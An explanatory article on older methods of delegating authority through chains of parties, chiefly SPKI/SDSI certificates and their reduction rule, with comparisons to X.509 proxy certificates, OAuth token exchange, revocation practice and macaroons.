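# Earlier systems for delegating authority through a chain: SPKI, grid proxy certificates, Kerberos, web-service tokens and powers of attorney

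## What does it mean to pass authority along a chain?

To delegate is to pass a right to act from one party to another. A patient lets a neighbour collect a prescription, or a computer user lets a backup program read her files. Delegation gets harder when the second party hands part of the job to a third, because the pharmacist or the server then has to deal with a party the patient or user may never have heard of. Five of the older ways to handle this are SPKI/SDSI certificates, the X.509 proxy certificates of grid computing, Kerberos delegation, the ActAs and OnBehalfOf tokens of web services, and the power of attorney in law. They share several ideas, which are easiest to learn from one small example.

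Maria wants to move a file, budget.xlsx, from her Drafts folder to her Archive folder. She asks service A, which manages documents at her company. Service A does not move files itself, so it asks service B, a transfer service, and B asks the file store, the server that holds both folders. Maria is the principal, the person on whose behalf everyone else acts. Each passing of authority from one party to the next is a hop (Maria to A, then A to B), and two or more hops make a chain. The file store is the relying party, which receives a credential (data offered as evidence of a right) and has to honour or refuse it.

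The store cannot simply check with Maria. Tuecke, Welch and colleagues (2004), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile*, describe an engineer who submits file transfers from his laptop and then goes offline, while the transfer service holds the jobs in a queue until after hours. The storage machines know nothing about that service when it finally connects. So the credential itself, or some third party, has to supply the answers to four questions:

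- Who began this?
- Who is asking now?
- What did each party allow the next one to do?
- Is it still allowed?

### Keys, certificates and access lists

The simplest tool is an access list, a table at the file store of who may do what. Maria is on the list, but adding service B would be awkward because B works for the whole company, so its entry would have to cover everyone's files. The entry also wouldn't show that Maria had asked for anything. The request therefore has to carry some evidence that she did, which in computing usually rests on cryptographic keys.

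A key pair is two long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. The owner's software can use the private key to compute a digital signature for a message. The signature is a string that depends on the key and on every character of the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits. The check fails if somebody has altered the message or signed it with a different key.

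A valid signature does not show whose key made it, so certificates link keys to names. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) recounts their history. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman proposed a public directory of keys, like a telephone book. Loren Kohnfelder wanted to avoid the performance problems of a central directory, so in his 1978 bachelor's thesis at MIT he put a name and a public key in a signed record, which he called a certificate. Even an untrustworthy person could carry one, because tampering would break the signature. This is the origin of offline verification, which means checking a credential from its own contents without asking whoever issued it.

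A certification authority is an organisation that signs certificates binding names to keys. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) explains that software starts with the public keys of only a few authorities. When it receives a certificate from an unfamiliar authority, it looks for a certification path, a chain of certificates in which each authority certifies the key of the next, starting from one the software already trusts.

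The file store can use such a path to identify who holds a key, but not to decide whether service B may move Maria's file. That decision requires different content in the certificate. Ellison and colleagues treat a certificate as a grant of power from the issuer who signs it to a subject. In this model, Maria can herself issue a certificate stating that the holder of service A's key may move files from her Drafts folder to her Archive. The access list remains, with one entry for Maria's key, and every certificate further down the chain gets its authority from that entry.

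### Expiry and revocation

A certificate states the dates between which it is valid. Sometimes it should stop working sooner, such as when an employee has left or a thief has the private key. Ending its validity early is called revocation, and there are two common ways to announce it.

One is a revocation list, a signed and dated list of cancelled serial numbers that the authority publishes at intervals. Cooper gives an hour, a day or a week as typical. If Maria cancels service A's authority at ten in the morning and the next list comes out at midnight, a request from B at three in the afternoon still passes. The store also has to run this check for every certificate in the chain, since cancelling A's authority invalidates B's.

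The other way is to ask the issuer at each use, which is faster but expensive. Let's Encrypt, a certification authority for websites, ran such a service until August 2025, and at its height it handled about 340 billion requests a month (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Let's Encrypt closed the service partly because of the cost, but mainly because each request showed it which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting, and a court could have compelled it to collect that information.

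Certificates that expire quickly need less revoking. Most Let's Encrypt certificates last 90 days and some last six days, and industry rules will cap lifetimes at 47 days from March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. For a job like Maria's, a certificate lasting a few hours would do. Ellison and colleagues argue that the choice of interval depends only on how long an issuer can tolerate other people relying on something the issuer knows is untrue. They expect risk management to determine this, probably based on the money at stake.

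### Credentials that work for whoever holds them

A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who has a copy, much like a cloakroom ticket. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it for OAuth, the usual standard for giving one web application access to a user's data in another. Among the dangers it lists is redirection, in which an attacker takes a token meant for one server and uses it at another that wrongly accepts it. Passing a token along a chain increases the risk of misuse because more parties hold it. If Maria's token goes from A to B to the file store, a thief who breaks into any of the three can use it until it expires.

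Proof of possession makes a stolen copy of a token mostly useless. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes a scheme in which the client makes a key pair and the issuing server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends a fresh signature covering the address it is calling, the time and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who has only the token cannot produce that signature, but malicious code running inside the client can use the key without stealing it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends tying tokens to their senders in this way but does not require it for ordinary access tokens.

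If Maria's token works only with service A's key, A cannot extend the chain by just handing the token to service B. B needs its own credential, and somebody has to make it.

### Impersonation and delegation

That new credential can present B to the file store in two ways. The first line below is the store's log entry under impersonation, and the second is its entry under delegation.

```
14:02  user=maria                        moved budget.xlsx to Archive
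14:02  user=maria  actor=B  earlier=A    moved budget.xlsx to Archive
```

Under impersonation, service B acts with Maria's rights and the store cannot tell the two apart. The entry is the same one that Maria would have produced by moving the file herself. Under delegation, B acts for Maria while its own identity stays visible. (Delegation is also the general word for passing on authority, and context has to separate the two senses.)

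In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues make the same distinction between impersonation and delegation, and give a sample token for each. The impersonation token names only the subject. The delegation token also has a field for the actor, which in the sample names an administrator working on a user's behalf. Actor fields can be nested, so a token can record that B is acting now and that A acted before it. Impersonation can also be limited, because the issuer can restrict a token's scope or lifetime without naming the actor.

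The distinction matters most after something goes wrong. Suppose the log shows that 4,000 files left Maria's folders at three in the morning. With impersonation, the investigators cannot tell from the log whether to suspect Maria, a thief with her password, or either service, so they will probably have to lock her account. With delegation, they can see that B made the requests and switch it off.

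### Narrowing authority at each hop

Attenuation means that each hop can keep authority the same or shrink it, and never enlarge it. Here is how it might look for Maria's file:

| Party | What it may do at the file store | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | Anything, in all her folders | No set end |
| Service A | Move any file from Drafts to Archive | 18:00 |
| Service B | Move budget.xlsx from Drafts to Archive | 15:00 |

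An attacker who takes over service B at noon can move one file, and only until three o'clock. With Maria's full rights, the attacker could delete everything she has.

The rule should hold even if an intermediary ignores it. Suppose service A writes B a credential for all of Maria's folders until midnight. In the scheme of Tuecke and colleagues, the relying party takes the intersection of all the limits in the chain, so B would still get no more than A had: files from Drafts to Archive, until 18:00. The store can enforce only the limits that its software can interpret.

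### The confused deputy

Attenuation limits the authority B receives from Maria, but not the authority B already holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

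Nobody had stolen a password or forged anything. The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it meant to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a party with real authority that someone tricks into using it for their own purpose. Service B would be a confused deputy if the store's access list let B move any file in the company. A colleague with no right to the payroll file could ask B to move it, and the store would allow the move because it would check only B's permission.

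Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers a capability, a single object that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user could then give the compiler only a file that the user was allowed to write. Passing Maria's authority along with her request follows the same principle, provided that B uses only that authority.

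### Who makes the next credential?

The systems differ in how service B gets its credential. With SPKI and proxy certificates, the holder of one credential makes the next one alone, while with Kerberos and web-service tokens, a central server issues each one.

Tuecke and colleagues describe how a holder, service A, passes authority to service B. B generates a key pair and sends the public key to A over a protected channel. A signs a certificate for that key with its own private key and sends the certificate back. Neither service sends a private key, and no third party takes part. When B goes to the file store, it presents the whole chain of certificates, and the store checks each signature back to a key it already trusts.

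In the central design, service A sends the token it received from Maria to an issuing server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token that will work at service B. Service B then does the same to get a token for the file store. This process is called token exchange. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute.

Holder-issued credentials offer better availability, since services A and B can finish Maria's job at night while every other server is down. In the central design, the chain stops if the issuing server fails, and Maria's one file can take three requests to that server (one for her own token and one for each exchange). Reusing tokens reduces the number of requests but requires longer token lifetimes. Holder-issued credentials can easily lose their advantage, because a store that checks revocation online depends on a central server again.

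Passing authority along a chain has both a benefit and a drawback for control. Ellison and colleagues describe a firewall in front of a US military network. With an access list, the firewall would need an enormous table, plus rules about who in the Army or the Navy could edit which part of it. With certificates, its list has one entry, for the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary signs for subordinates, they sign for theirs, and eventually an enlisted man gets permission to use one protocol, with no right to pass it on. Each person makes a small decision that they understand. The drawback is that Maria does not choose whom service A passes her authority to, unless her certificate forbids A to pass anything on. If she changes her mind, every store that might see the chain has to be told.

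An operator of a central server can immediately refuse service B its next token, but that does not cancel tokens already issued. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one, so cancelling Maria's token does not by itself cancel the one A got in exchange. The server is also an attractive target because an intruder there could make tokens in anyone's name, whereas a stolen proxy certificate exposes only one user's rights, and only until it expires.

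Records are easier to keep when a central server issues every credential, because it sees each hop and can log it. That raises a privacy problem much like the one that Aas gives as the main reason for ending status checks. When holders issue credentials, service A can sign for a dozen other services and nobody else learns of it until one of them presents its credential to the store. Even then, the store may learn little about the chain. Tuecke and colleagues wanted a relying party to be able to reject any chain that had passed through a compromised service, but they could not agree on what the record should contain, and left it out. Token exchange can carry the names of earlier actors, but the standard calls them "informational only" and forbids the store to consider them when deciding on access. A store that learns of a break-in at service A therefore cannot refuse B's request on that ground.

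## How did SPKI/SDSI reduce a chain of certificates to a decision?

In SPKI/SDSI, each holder of a credential writes the next one, and the rule for judging the resulting chain is short enough to apply by hand. The design combined two projects. In 1996 Ron Rivest and Butler Lampson proposed SDSI (Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure), which was mainly about naming keys. Around the same time, Carl Ellison and others were developing SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), which was mainly about granting permissions to keys. Clarke, Elien and colleagues (2001), in *Certificate chain discovery in SPKI/SDSI*, trace both projects partly to dissatisfaction with X.509, the format that certification authorities use, which the designers found too complex and inflexible. The projects merged in 1997. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet,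 published the theory as RFC 2693, an experimental document rather than a standard. Few systems ever used the design.

### Giving permission to a key

RFC 2693, by Ellison and colleagues, begins with a complaint about ordinary certificates. A server that receives one has to decide whether to permit something, and the data it needs is "almost never the spelling of a keyholder's name." A name is useful only for looking up something else, such as a row in a staff database or a memory of having met the person. That worked in the 1970s, when people mostly dealt with people they had met. On the internet, a server gets requests from strangers whose names lead to no record. A worldwide database of facts about everyone could supply those records, but the public would probably reject it as a massive invasion of privacy.

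Putting a name in the middle also adds a point of attack. The server then needs two certificates, one giving J. Smith permission to read the files and another linking J. Smith to a key. Different organisations usually issue them, so an attacker who corrupts either one gets in. Somebody also has to judge whether both certificates mean the same J. Smith, and may guess wrong. (The two-certificate method loses both weaknesses when one issuer signs both.)

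An SPKI certificate grants permission directly to a key instead of a name, which leaves only one issuer to trust. The SPKI documents use the word "principal" for the key, not for its owner. Investigators who want a name after some wrongdoing can still look up the key's owner in a separate record. Forging that record might mislead them but would not give the forger access to the files.

### Names that chain

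People who write permissions still want names for keys. SDSI lets each key's owner choose their own names for other keys, like the contacts in a phone. If George calls one key "fred", and Fred calls another key "sam", George can write "fred sam" to mean the key that Fred calls "sam". Someone else's "fred" can be a different key, because there is no global register of names. To make "fred sam" clear to a stranger, the writer puts George's public key, or a fingerprint of it, at the front.

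A name certificate has four fields: the issuer's key, the name, what the name stands for, and the dates of validity. A server works out a long name by replacing it from the left, one certificate at a time. Suppose a university's list admits "K_univ faculty secretary", where K_univ is the university's key:

```
K_univ faculty secretary
   K_univ faculty    means  K_prof    →   K_prof secretary
   K_prof secretary  means  K_lee     →   K_lee
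```

One name can stand for many keys. The university issues a "faculty" certificate for each professor, so the single entry above admits every professor's secretary, provided that all the professors use the word "secretary" the same way. Names also make it easier to replace keys. If Lee gets a new key, only the professor's certificate for "secretary" has to change, not the university's list. Clarke and colleagues therefore recommend long names over keys wherever possible.

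### The five fields and the rule

The certificates that grant permissions have five fields, and SPKI calls the set a 5-tuple:

- The issuer is the key that makes the grant, or the word "Self" for the server's own list.
- The subject is the key or name that receives it.
- The delegation flag is true if the subject may pass the permission on, and false otherwise.
- The authorization is what the subject may do.
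- The validity is a start date and an end date. A missing start date means that the grant has always applied, and a missing end date means that it never expires.

The server first checks the signature on every certificate and copies each certificate's fields into its own memory as a 5-tuple. The calculation that follows doesn't use the signatures. The server also turns the entries on its own list into 5-tuples. These entries are unsigned because they never leave the machine.

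The server then combines two 5-tuples at a time with this rule:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

The rule applies only if S₁ = I₂, so that the two grants connect, and D₁ is true. The two grants' permissions must also overlap, and so must their dates. The symbol ∩ means the part that both have in common.

Suppose a file server has a professor's key on its access list. The professor signs a certificate for a student, and the student signs one for a key on his laptop.

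| | Issuer | Subject | Flag | Authorization | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self | Professor | true | Read and write all files | 1 January to 30 June |
| 2 | Professor | Student | true | Read all files | 1 February to 31 December |
| 3 | Student | Laptop | false | Read the survey folder | From 1 March, no end |

Rows 1 and 2 combine because the professor is the subject of row 1 and the issuer of row 2, and the flag in row 1 is true. The result then combines with row 3:

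```
Self → Student   true    read all files           1 February to 30 June
Self → Laptop    false   read the survey folder   1 March to 30 June
```

The last line has the same effect as if the server's owner had put the laptop's key on the list directly. The laptop signs its request with that key, and the server lets it read the survey folder until 30 June. The professor's December date made no difference, because she could not give the student more time than she had herself.

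The intersection of dates takes the later start and the earlier end. A laptop certificate starting on 1 July would fail because the student's authority ends the day before. Permissions are lists of words, and the server compares them position by position. In simplified form, the ones above would be `(files (* set read write))`, `(files read)` and `(files read survey)`. If two lists match except that one has extra words at the end, the result is the longer list. That is safe only if every extra word narrows the permission. If an application's designer added a word that widened it, such as "and-subfolders", the holder of `(files read survey)` could sign `(files read survey and-subfolders)`, and the rule would accept the larger permission.

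Suppose the professor had set the flag in row 2 to false. Rows 1 and 2 would still combine, because that step depends on the server's flag, and the student could read files until 30 June. But the result would carry the professor's false flag, so it would not combine with row 3. The laptop's certificate would give it no access to this server, even with a valid signature and valid dates. Changing the order of the calculation would not help, since rows 2 and 3 would not combine either. The student would need a new certificate from the professor with a true flag. The student could keep the old one, because SPKI has no certificates that take a permission away, and one valid chain is enough.

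### How many hops should a certificate allow?

The designers disagreed about whether to limit delegation, and Ellison and colleagues describe three camps. One wanted no control, because a student whose professor forbids him to delegate can still copy his private key onto the laptop, or run a program that signs whatever the laptop sends it. Both are worse than delegating by certificate because they let the laptop impersonate the student, and the server would see only the student's key.

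Others wanted the yes/no flag. They gave the example of the US Commerce Department, which might let a software manufacturer that had signed a legal agreement with it declare its own cryptographic products exportable. The department would not want the manufacturer to pass that power on to a company that had not signed such an agreement.

The remaining camp wanted a number, so that an issuer could allow, say, two more hops and no further. This was the original design. It lost because nobody could predict the right number: a user can always need one more hop, for example to a temporary key on a laptop. A number would also do little to stop a permission from spreading, since nothing limits how many certificates a holder signs at each level. A student with one hop left could still sign for five hundred keys. (Proxy certificates, the grid-computing design, do carry such a number.)

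The group chose the flag. It replied to those who wanted no control that most users value their private keys too much to lend them, or keep them in hardware that does not allow copying. It admitted that a signing program would still get round the flag, though a machine without a network connection would make that harder. Lack of a connection is less of an obstacle now than in 1999, because few machines stay offline for long.

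The flag doesn't let an issuer grant the right to delegate a permission without the right to use it. The group saw no benefit in separating the two, because anyone who could delegate the permission could create a second key and sign a certificate granting the permission to that key.

A key holder can also get around the flag by using SPKI names. Suppose the professor grants read access to the name "K_student devices" and sets the flag to false. The student defines "devices" under his key, so he can add any key to it with a name certificate, and the flag does not apply to name certificates. Ellison and colleagues describe this as useful, because it lets someone keep a master key locked away and give its permissions to a working key that changes often. But an issuer who wants the permission to stay with one key has to grant it to that key directly.

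### Requiring several keys to agree

A certificate's subject can also be a group of N keys, any K of which must agree. Each of the K keys signs certificates that lead to the same final key. The server intersects the K results, so the final key gets only what all K keys granted.

The main use of a threshold is to protect the keys on the server's own list, since whoever steals one of those gets everything under it. In an example from Ellison and colleagues, any three of seven keys can grant ordinary access, and any five can edit the list. A thief with two keys can grant nothing. If the owners lose two keys, they still have the five needed to replace them, so the group can outlive all its original keys.

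The members of a group can be names as well as keys, so one person may count as more than one member. Clarke and colleagues describe a certificate that requires two of three members: the MIT faculty, Intel's researchers, and Alice. If Alice is on the MIT faculty, her signature alone is enough because it counts for both. Even if all three members are plain keys, the server can't tell whether two of them belong to the same person. An organisation that wants two people to approve a payment has to check that no one person can count as two members before it writes the certificate.

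### Revocation without surprises

Suppose the professor wants to cancel the student's certificate in April. Early revocation lists worked like the printed books of bad cheque and credit card numbers that supermarkets once kept at the till. A new book replaced the old one whenever it arrived, and the clerk accepted any number not in the current book. Ellison and colleagues compare such lists to "wandering anti-matter", which destroys a cancelled certificate if the two happen to meet. Two servers could give different answers to the same request at the same moment. An attacker could also keep a cancelled certificate working by blocking delivery of the new list, without breaking any cryptography.

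SPKI requires every decision to be deterministic, so that the answer does not depend on which messages have arrived. If a certificate is subject to a revocation list, it must name the key that will sign the list. Each list must have a start date and an end date, and the periods they cover must not overlap. The server cannot accept the certificate without the list for the current period. An attacker who blocks delivery of that list can therefore deny the student access, but cannot preserve access that the list revokes.

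The reduction also uses the list's dates. If the professor's key issues a list each month, and the student's certificate is not on the April list, the reduction gives the student authority from 1 to 30 April instead of 1 February to 30 June. The laptop's authority shrinks in the same way, so in May the laptop will need the May list.

The disadvantage is that the professor can't issue an emergency list if she changes her mind partway through April. She can shorten the period or require a one-time check at every use. Whoever needs the confirmation sends a random number to a checking service, which returns it in a signed answer. An attacker can't reuse an old answer because it would contain the wrong number.

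Rivest, one of the designers, came to doubt the whole arrangement. In business, the party that accepts a certificate usually bears the loss if it is bad, so he argued that this party, not the issuer, should decide how recent the evidence must be. Ellison and colleagues thought the idea deserved more study but left it out of the design.

### Finding the chain

The requester must supply the certificates in the right order, which keeps the server's work simple. This is easy in the example because the professor gives the student a certificate, and the student passes it to the laptop together with his own.

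Reaching a decision is harder when someone holds dozens of certificates from different people, many of which use names. In a typical case described by Clarke and colleagues, Alice asks for a protected file, and the server refuses and sends back its access control list. The list admits the finance group and lets its members delegate. One of Alice's certificates puts the accounting group inside finance, a second puts Bob in accounting, and a third gives Bob's key. A fourth, issued by Bob's key, grants access to "Alice" as another key defines that name, and a fifth ties that name to Alice's own key. With the list entry, these certificates make a chain of six.

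This looks like finding a route on a map, with keys and names as towns and certificates as one-way roads. But two certificates can produce a name that appears in neither of them. If the list admits "K0 MIT faculty secretary" and a certificate defines "K0 MIT" as K5, the next stop is "K5 faculty secretary", which may not be on the map. So the algorithm deals with names before it looks for a route:

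1. Discard every certificate that has expired or that does not cover the permission Alice wants.
2. Find certificates that define a name directly as a key. Use them to shorten the names in other certificates, add the results to the collection, and repeat until nothing new appears. Each replacement makes a name shorter, so the process has to end.
3. Keep only the grants to single keys, and discard any with a false flag unless the recipient is Alice's own key.
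4. Search for a path from Self to Alice's key.
5. Write out the original certificates behind that path.

For n certificates in which the longest subject has l parts, the worst-case running time grows in proportion to n³l. If each conclusion follows from the certificates in only one way, which the designers expect to be usual, the bound drops to n²l. With 1,000 certificates and three-part names, this reduces the bound from three billion steps to three million, ignoring constant factors. Clarke and colleagues expect the time to be roughly linear in practice, although they argue for this without measuring it. They also cite a proof that no general algorithm can answer the same kind of question in PolicyMaker, a rival system with a more flexible language.

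In contrived cases, the written-out chain in step 5 becomes exponentially long because it repeats the same certificates many times. A format that lets later lines reuse earlier results avoids this and takes no more work to produce or check.

The algorithm requires Alice to have the certificates already. If one is on somebody else's computer, the search fails and Alice has to find out whom to ask. *Distributed certificate-chain discovery in SPKI/SDSI* (Schwoon, Wang and colleagues, 2005) addresses how to search across several sites.

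### Does reduction give the right answers?

RFC 2693 presents reduction as one procedure that a developer may follow, and it explains parts of it only loosely. To check whether the procedure is correct, one needs a definition of what the certificates mean that does not depend on it. Halpern and van der Meyden, in *A logical reconstruction of SPKI*, supply one. At any moment, each name stands for a set of keys. For any two keys and any action, there is a number:

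- 0 if the first key has given the second no permission for the action
- 1 if the second key may perform it
- 2 if the second key may also pass the permission on

If k₁ gives k₂ a 2 and k₂ gives k₃ some number, then k₁ must give k₃ at least that number. The certificates set minimums for some of the values. A set of certificates is interpreted as the lowest values that satisfy all of them, so nobody has a permission that the certificates do not require.

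In the example, the server gives the professor a 2 for reading a file in the survey folder in April. The professor gives the student a 2, and the student gives the laptop a 1, so the server must give the laptop at least a 1. If the professor's flag were false, she would give the student only a 1, and nothing would raise the laptop above 0.

Halpern and van der Meyden prove that every conclusion that reduction reaches is true under this definition. They also prove that reduction reaches every true conclusion about one key, one action and one moment. A server has to answer this kind of question when a request comes in, so in everyday use reduction allows exactly what it should. Their proof does not cover K-of-N groups.

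The converse fails for broader questions. If the professor gives the student one certificate for January to March and another for April to June, the student has access from January to June, but the rule can't derive this because combining 5-tuples only narrows them. Halpern and van der Meyden fix this by adding rules that join grants. Li and Mitchell, in *Understanding SPKI/SDSI Using First-Order Logic*, find the same gap in permissions. If one certificate covers the numbers 1 to 5 and another covers 4 to 10, the holder should have everything from 2 to 7, but reduction can't derive this. They doubt that any procedure could be complete for SPKI, because some pairs of permissions have an overlap that SPKI's notation can't express.

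The gap matters most when a server summarizes a chain. RFC 2693 lets a server reduce a long chain once and sign a single certificate with the result, so that others do not have to repeat the work. That certificate can understate what the holder may do, which is inconvenient but gives no one access they should not have.

Halpern and van der Meyden also use the logic to show that adding certificates, including revocation lists, never removes a conclusion, so a requester gains nothing by hiding a certificate from the server. This result depends on the rule that revocation lists must not cover overlapping periods. If an issuer mistakenly signed two lists for April, with the student's certificate on only one, the student could present the other. Neither RFC 2693 nor Halpern and van der Meyden explain what the server should do in that case.

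## Why did SPKI find few users, and which later systems took up its ideas?

The SPKI working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published only two RFCs, RFC 2693 and a list of requirements, and both were Experimental (IETF, *Simple Public Key Infrastructure (spki)*). Programmers also needed the exact layout of a certificate, which never got past a draft. *Simple Public Key Certificate* (Lampson, Ylonen and colleagues, March 1998) was the last version, and it expired. The IETF closed the group in February 2001 (mailing-list message, February 2001).

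Two years later, someone preparing a security course asked on a cryptography mailing list why the work had stopped. Ellison (2003), one of the designers, replied in *SDSI/SPKI background* that developers had gone ahead and used the draft, and he blamed himself for not turning it into an RFC. He said the group had moved on to products and research, and that "standards writing is fundamentally boring."

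### Who used it

Ellison's web page for developers, *SPKI/SDSI Certificates* (2004), lists the uses he knew of. Hewlett-Packard's eSpeak product used SPKI certificates to specify and delegate access. Intel's open-source security toolkit, CDSA, could build the certificates and carry out reduction, and SILC, a secure chat project, used them alongside X.509. Most of the other entries are code libraries and research, such as a scheme for managing software licences with smartcards (1999) and an MIT thesis on controlling access to web pages (2001). Oscar Canovas told a workshop in April 2002 that his university had put SPKI delegation into its production smartcard system (Smith, Polk and Hastings, *1st Annual PKI Research Workshop Proceedings*, 2003).

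These systems did not have to work with each other, and Ellison (2003), in *closed systems*, said that most of the implementations he had seen in the field would not interoperate. Each typically had one vendor, which followed the theory faithfully but made its own choices about the format.

Whether SPKI failed depends on what it was for. Ellison described it as a tool for use inside other products. In his slides *How to build a PKI that works*, Peter Gutmann, a security researcher and harsh critic of X.509, put SPKI among the systems "doing fairly well" in their own area. But the working group had a much larger aim, which SPKI came nowhere near meeting. Its charter, quoted in *Simple Public Key Certificate* (Ellison, Frantz and Thomas, 1997), called for internet standards covering encrypted email, web documents and payments, among other things.

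### Why it stayed small

One common explanation for SPKI's small number of users is that X.509 was established first. By 2002 the main browsers supported X.509, and Gutmann, in *PKI*, counted just under a hundred certification authorities built into Netscape 6 and more than a hundred in Internet Explorer 6. This probably explains why websites did not identify themselves with SPKI certificates. It explains less about permissions, SPKI's main subject, because X.509 was not established there either. Gutmann argued that X.509 was not used significantly outside a few closed environments, and complained that the only thing an X.509 certificate can really assert is that it is an X.509 certificate.

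Grid computing offers better evidence that X.509's head start held SPKI back. Scientists there did need to delegate, but the designers extended X.509 with proxy certificates instead of adopting SPKI. They had probably heard of SPKI, since one of them, Steve Tuecke, sat on the programme committee of the 2002 workshop with Ellison.

Grid computing is also evidence against the claim that nobody wanted delegation. Outside grid computing, that claim is mostly conjecture. The closest evidence from the period concerns certificates in general. At the 2002 workshop Rich Guida, who favoured X.509, listed what was holding it back: too many old applications, too few applications that could use certificates, managers who did not want to go first, and office politics. He ranked technical problems last. These obstacles would have slowed SPKI at least as much.

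The data format may also have discouraged users. SPKI certificates consist of S-expressions, the nested lists in parentheses familiar from Lisp. In their draft of 17 March 1997, the designers Ellison, Frantz and Thomas decided not to require S-expressions, for fear of forcing every application to include list-processing code. Eight days later they issued a new draft that used S-expressions, to prepare for the merger with SDSI. Their concern is not evidence that anyone rejected SPKI because of the format. The format has outlived the certificates. Rivest and Eastlake finally published it as an RFC, *Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) S-Expressions*, in 2025, and the encryption programs GnuPG and RNP use it today.

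There is better evidence that the missing specification did harm. The course writer suggested that an open standard would have been reasonable, and Ellison agreed. He wrote that with one common language, people might have built shared tools, such as a certificate viewer or a service for finding chains. In 2004 Gutmann called SPKI underspecified on a mailing list for developers of SSH, the remote-login protocol. An SSH developer replied that the only SPKI-like thing in his program so far was the format of its list of known servers.

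There is also some support for the explanation that SPKI put too much burden on holders. In *Reducing the Dependence of Trust-Management Systems on PKI*, Wang, Jha and colleagues wrote that SPKI/SDSI had "seen limited deployment" and named two major hurdles: somebody has to find chains whose certificates are stored on different computers, and every user needs a key pair. This is informed opinion, since they did not survey anyone who had rejected SPKI and were proposing a remedy for the second hurdle.

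Their remedy has users log in through Kerberos, which many organisations already ran, and a server at each site signs certificates for them. Only the site then needs a key pair, but users depend on a central server again, which gives up some of what made SPKI distinctive.

Revocation was a burden for everyone, so it can't explain why SPKI did worse than X.509. Gutmann describes an X.509 certificate system at Johnson & Johnson with 60,000 users, whose revocation list passed a megabyte in its first year. Users had to download the whole list to check one certificate. In a US government project, each use of an X.509 certificate cost between 40 cents and $1.20. Gutmann thought SPKI handled the problem better because it checks whether a certificate is valid now, not whether anyone has cancelled it.

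The difficulty of revocation may help explain why certificates did worse than plain access lists. An administrator can delete a line from a list, but copies of a certificate may be anywhere. Ellison conceded this advantage but argued that certificates make sense when the network may be down. He said that a designer who wants them to work during an outage must accept either stale answers or refusals. He also pointed out that each revocation has to be decided by a person, who is not always reachable either.

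The last explanation is commercial. Ellison wrote that SPKI "doesn't lead to an industry" and that sellers of certificates were hostile to it. The economic logic is plausible because under SPKI the owner of a resource signs the grants, so nobody needs to pay an outside company to vouch for names. Still, Ellison was describing his opponents, and he gave no example of a seller blocking a project. In 1997 he and his co-authors had expected commercial authorities to issue SPKI certificates if customers asked for them.

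PolicyMaker and KeyNote were rivals to SPKI from the same period. Matt Blaze, Joan Feigenbaum and Jack Lacy designed PolicyMaker so that a certificate could contain a small program that computes the permission. KeyNote, its successor, used a simpler language in plain text. Google researchers later grouped these systems with SPKI and found that such systems had "seen little use in the Cloud", meaning services that companies run over the internet. They suggested that this was due to the computation that public-key cryptography requires, the need for coordination between organisations, and complexity. If KeyNote also found few users without using S-expressions, that format was probably not what held SPKI back.

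### Macaroons: a chain of keyed hashes

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues wanted SPKI's delegation without the public keys. *Macaroons* (2014) builds on the bearer tokens that web services already used, such as the cookie a site stores in a browser after login. Any holder of a macaroon, their new token, can add restrictions, called caveats, but cannot remove any.

The method uses a keyed hash, a function that takes a secret key and some text and produces a short, fixed-length value. Only someone with the key can compute the value, and nobody can work out the key from the value.

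Suppose the file store makes a macaroon for Maria, who wants service A to archive her file with the help of service B. The store keeps a secret key K, and H stands for the keyed hash:

```
v0 = H(K,  "macaroon 4471: Maria's folders")          Maria holds v0
v1 = H(v0, "only move files from Drafts to Archive")
v2 = H(v1, "only before 18:00")                       service A holds v2
v3 = H(v2, "only budget.xlsx")
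v4 = H(v3, "only before 15:00")                       service B holds v4
```

Each value is the key for the next line. Maria adds two restrictions and sends A the text so far and v2, but not v0 or v1. Service A adds two more and sends B all five lines of text and v4. Neither has to contact the store to add restrictions.

When B makes its request, it sends the text and v4. The store uses the number 4471 to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with v4. It then checks that every restriction holds for this request. If the store does not recognise a restriction, it treats it as false and rejects the request.

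Service B cannot delete "only before 15:00", because the shorter text requires v3, and B cannot get v3 from v4. B can add "only before 23:00", but the earlier limits still apply. The store therefore only has to check that every line is true, and does not need SPKI's rule for intersecting permissions.

A restriction can also require evidence from a third party. For example, service A might let B's request work only while Maria is logged in at a separate login service. A creates a new key and encrypts one copy for the login service, along with the condition to check, and another for the file store, using the current value in the chain. B takes the first copy to the login service, which checks the condition and uses the key to make a second, short-lived macaroon. B then sends both macaroons to the store, which decrypts its copy of the key and verifies the second macaroon. The store needs no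 relationship with the login service and does not learn who Maria is.

If B sent this second macaroon to a fraudulent site by mistake, the site could use it to satisfy the same condition on a macaroon of its own. B's software therefore ties the second macaroon to the main one before sending, for example by hashing their final values together.

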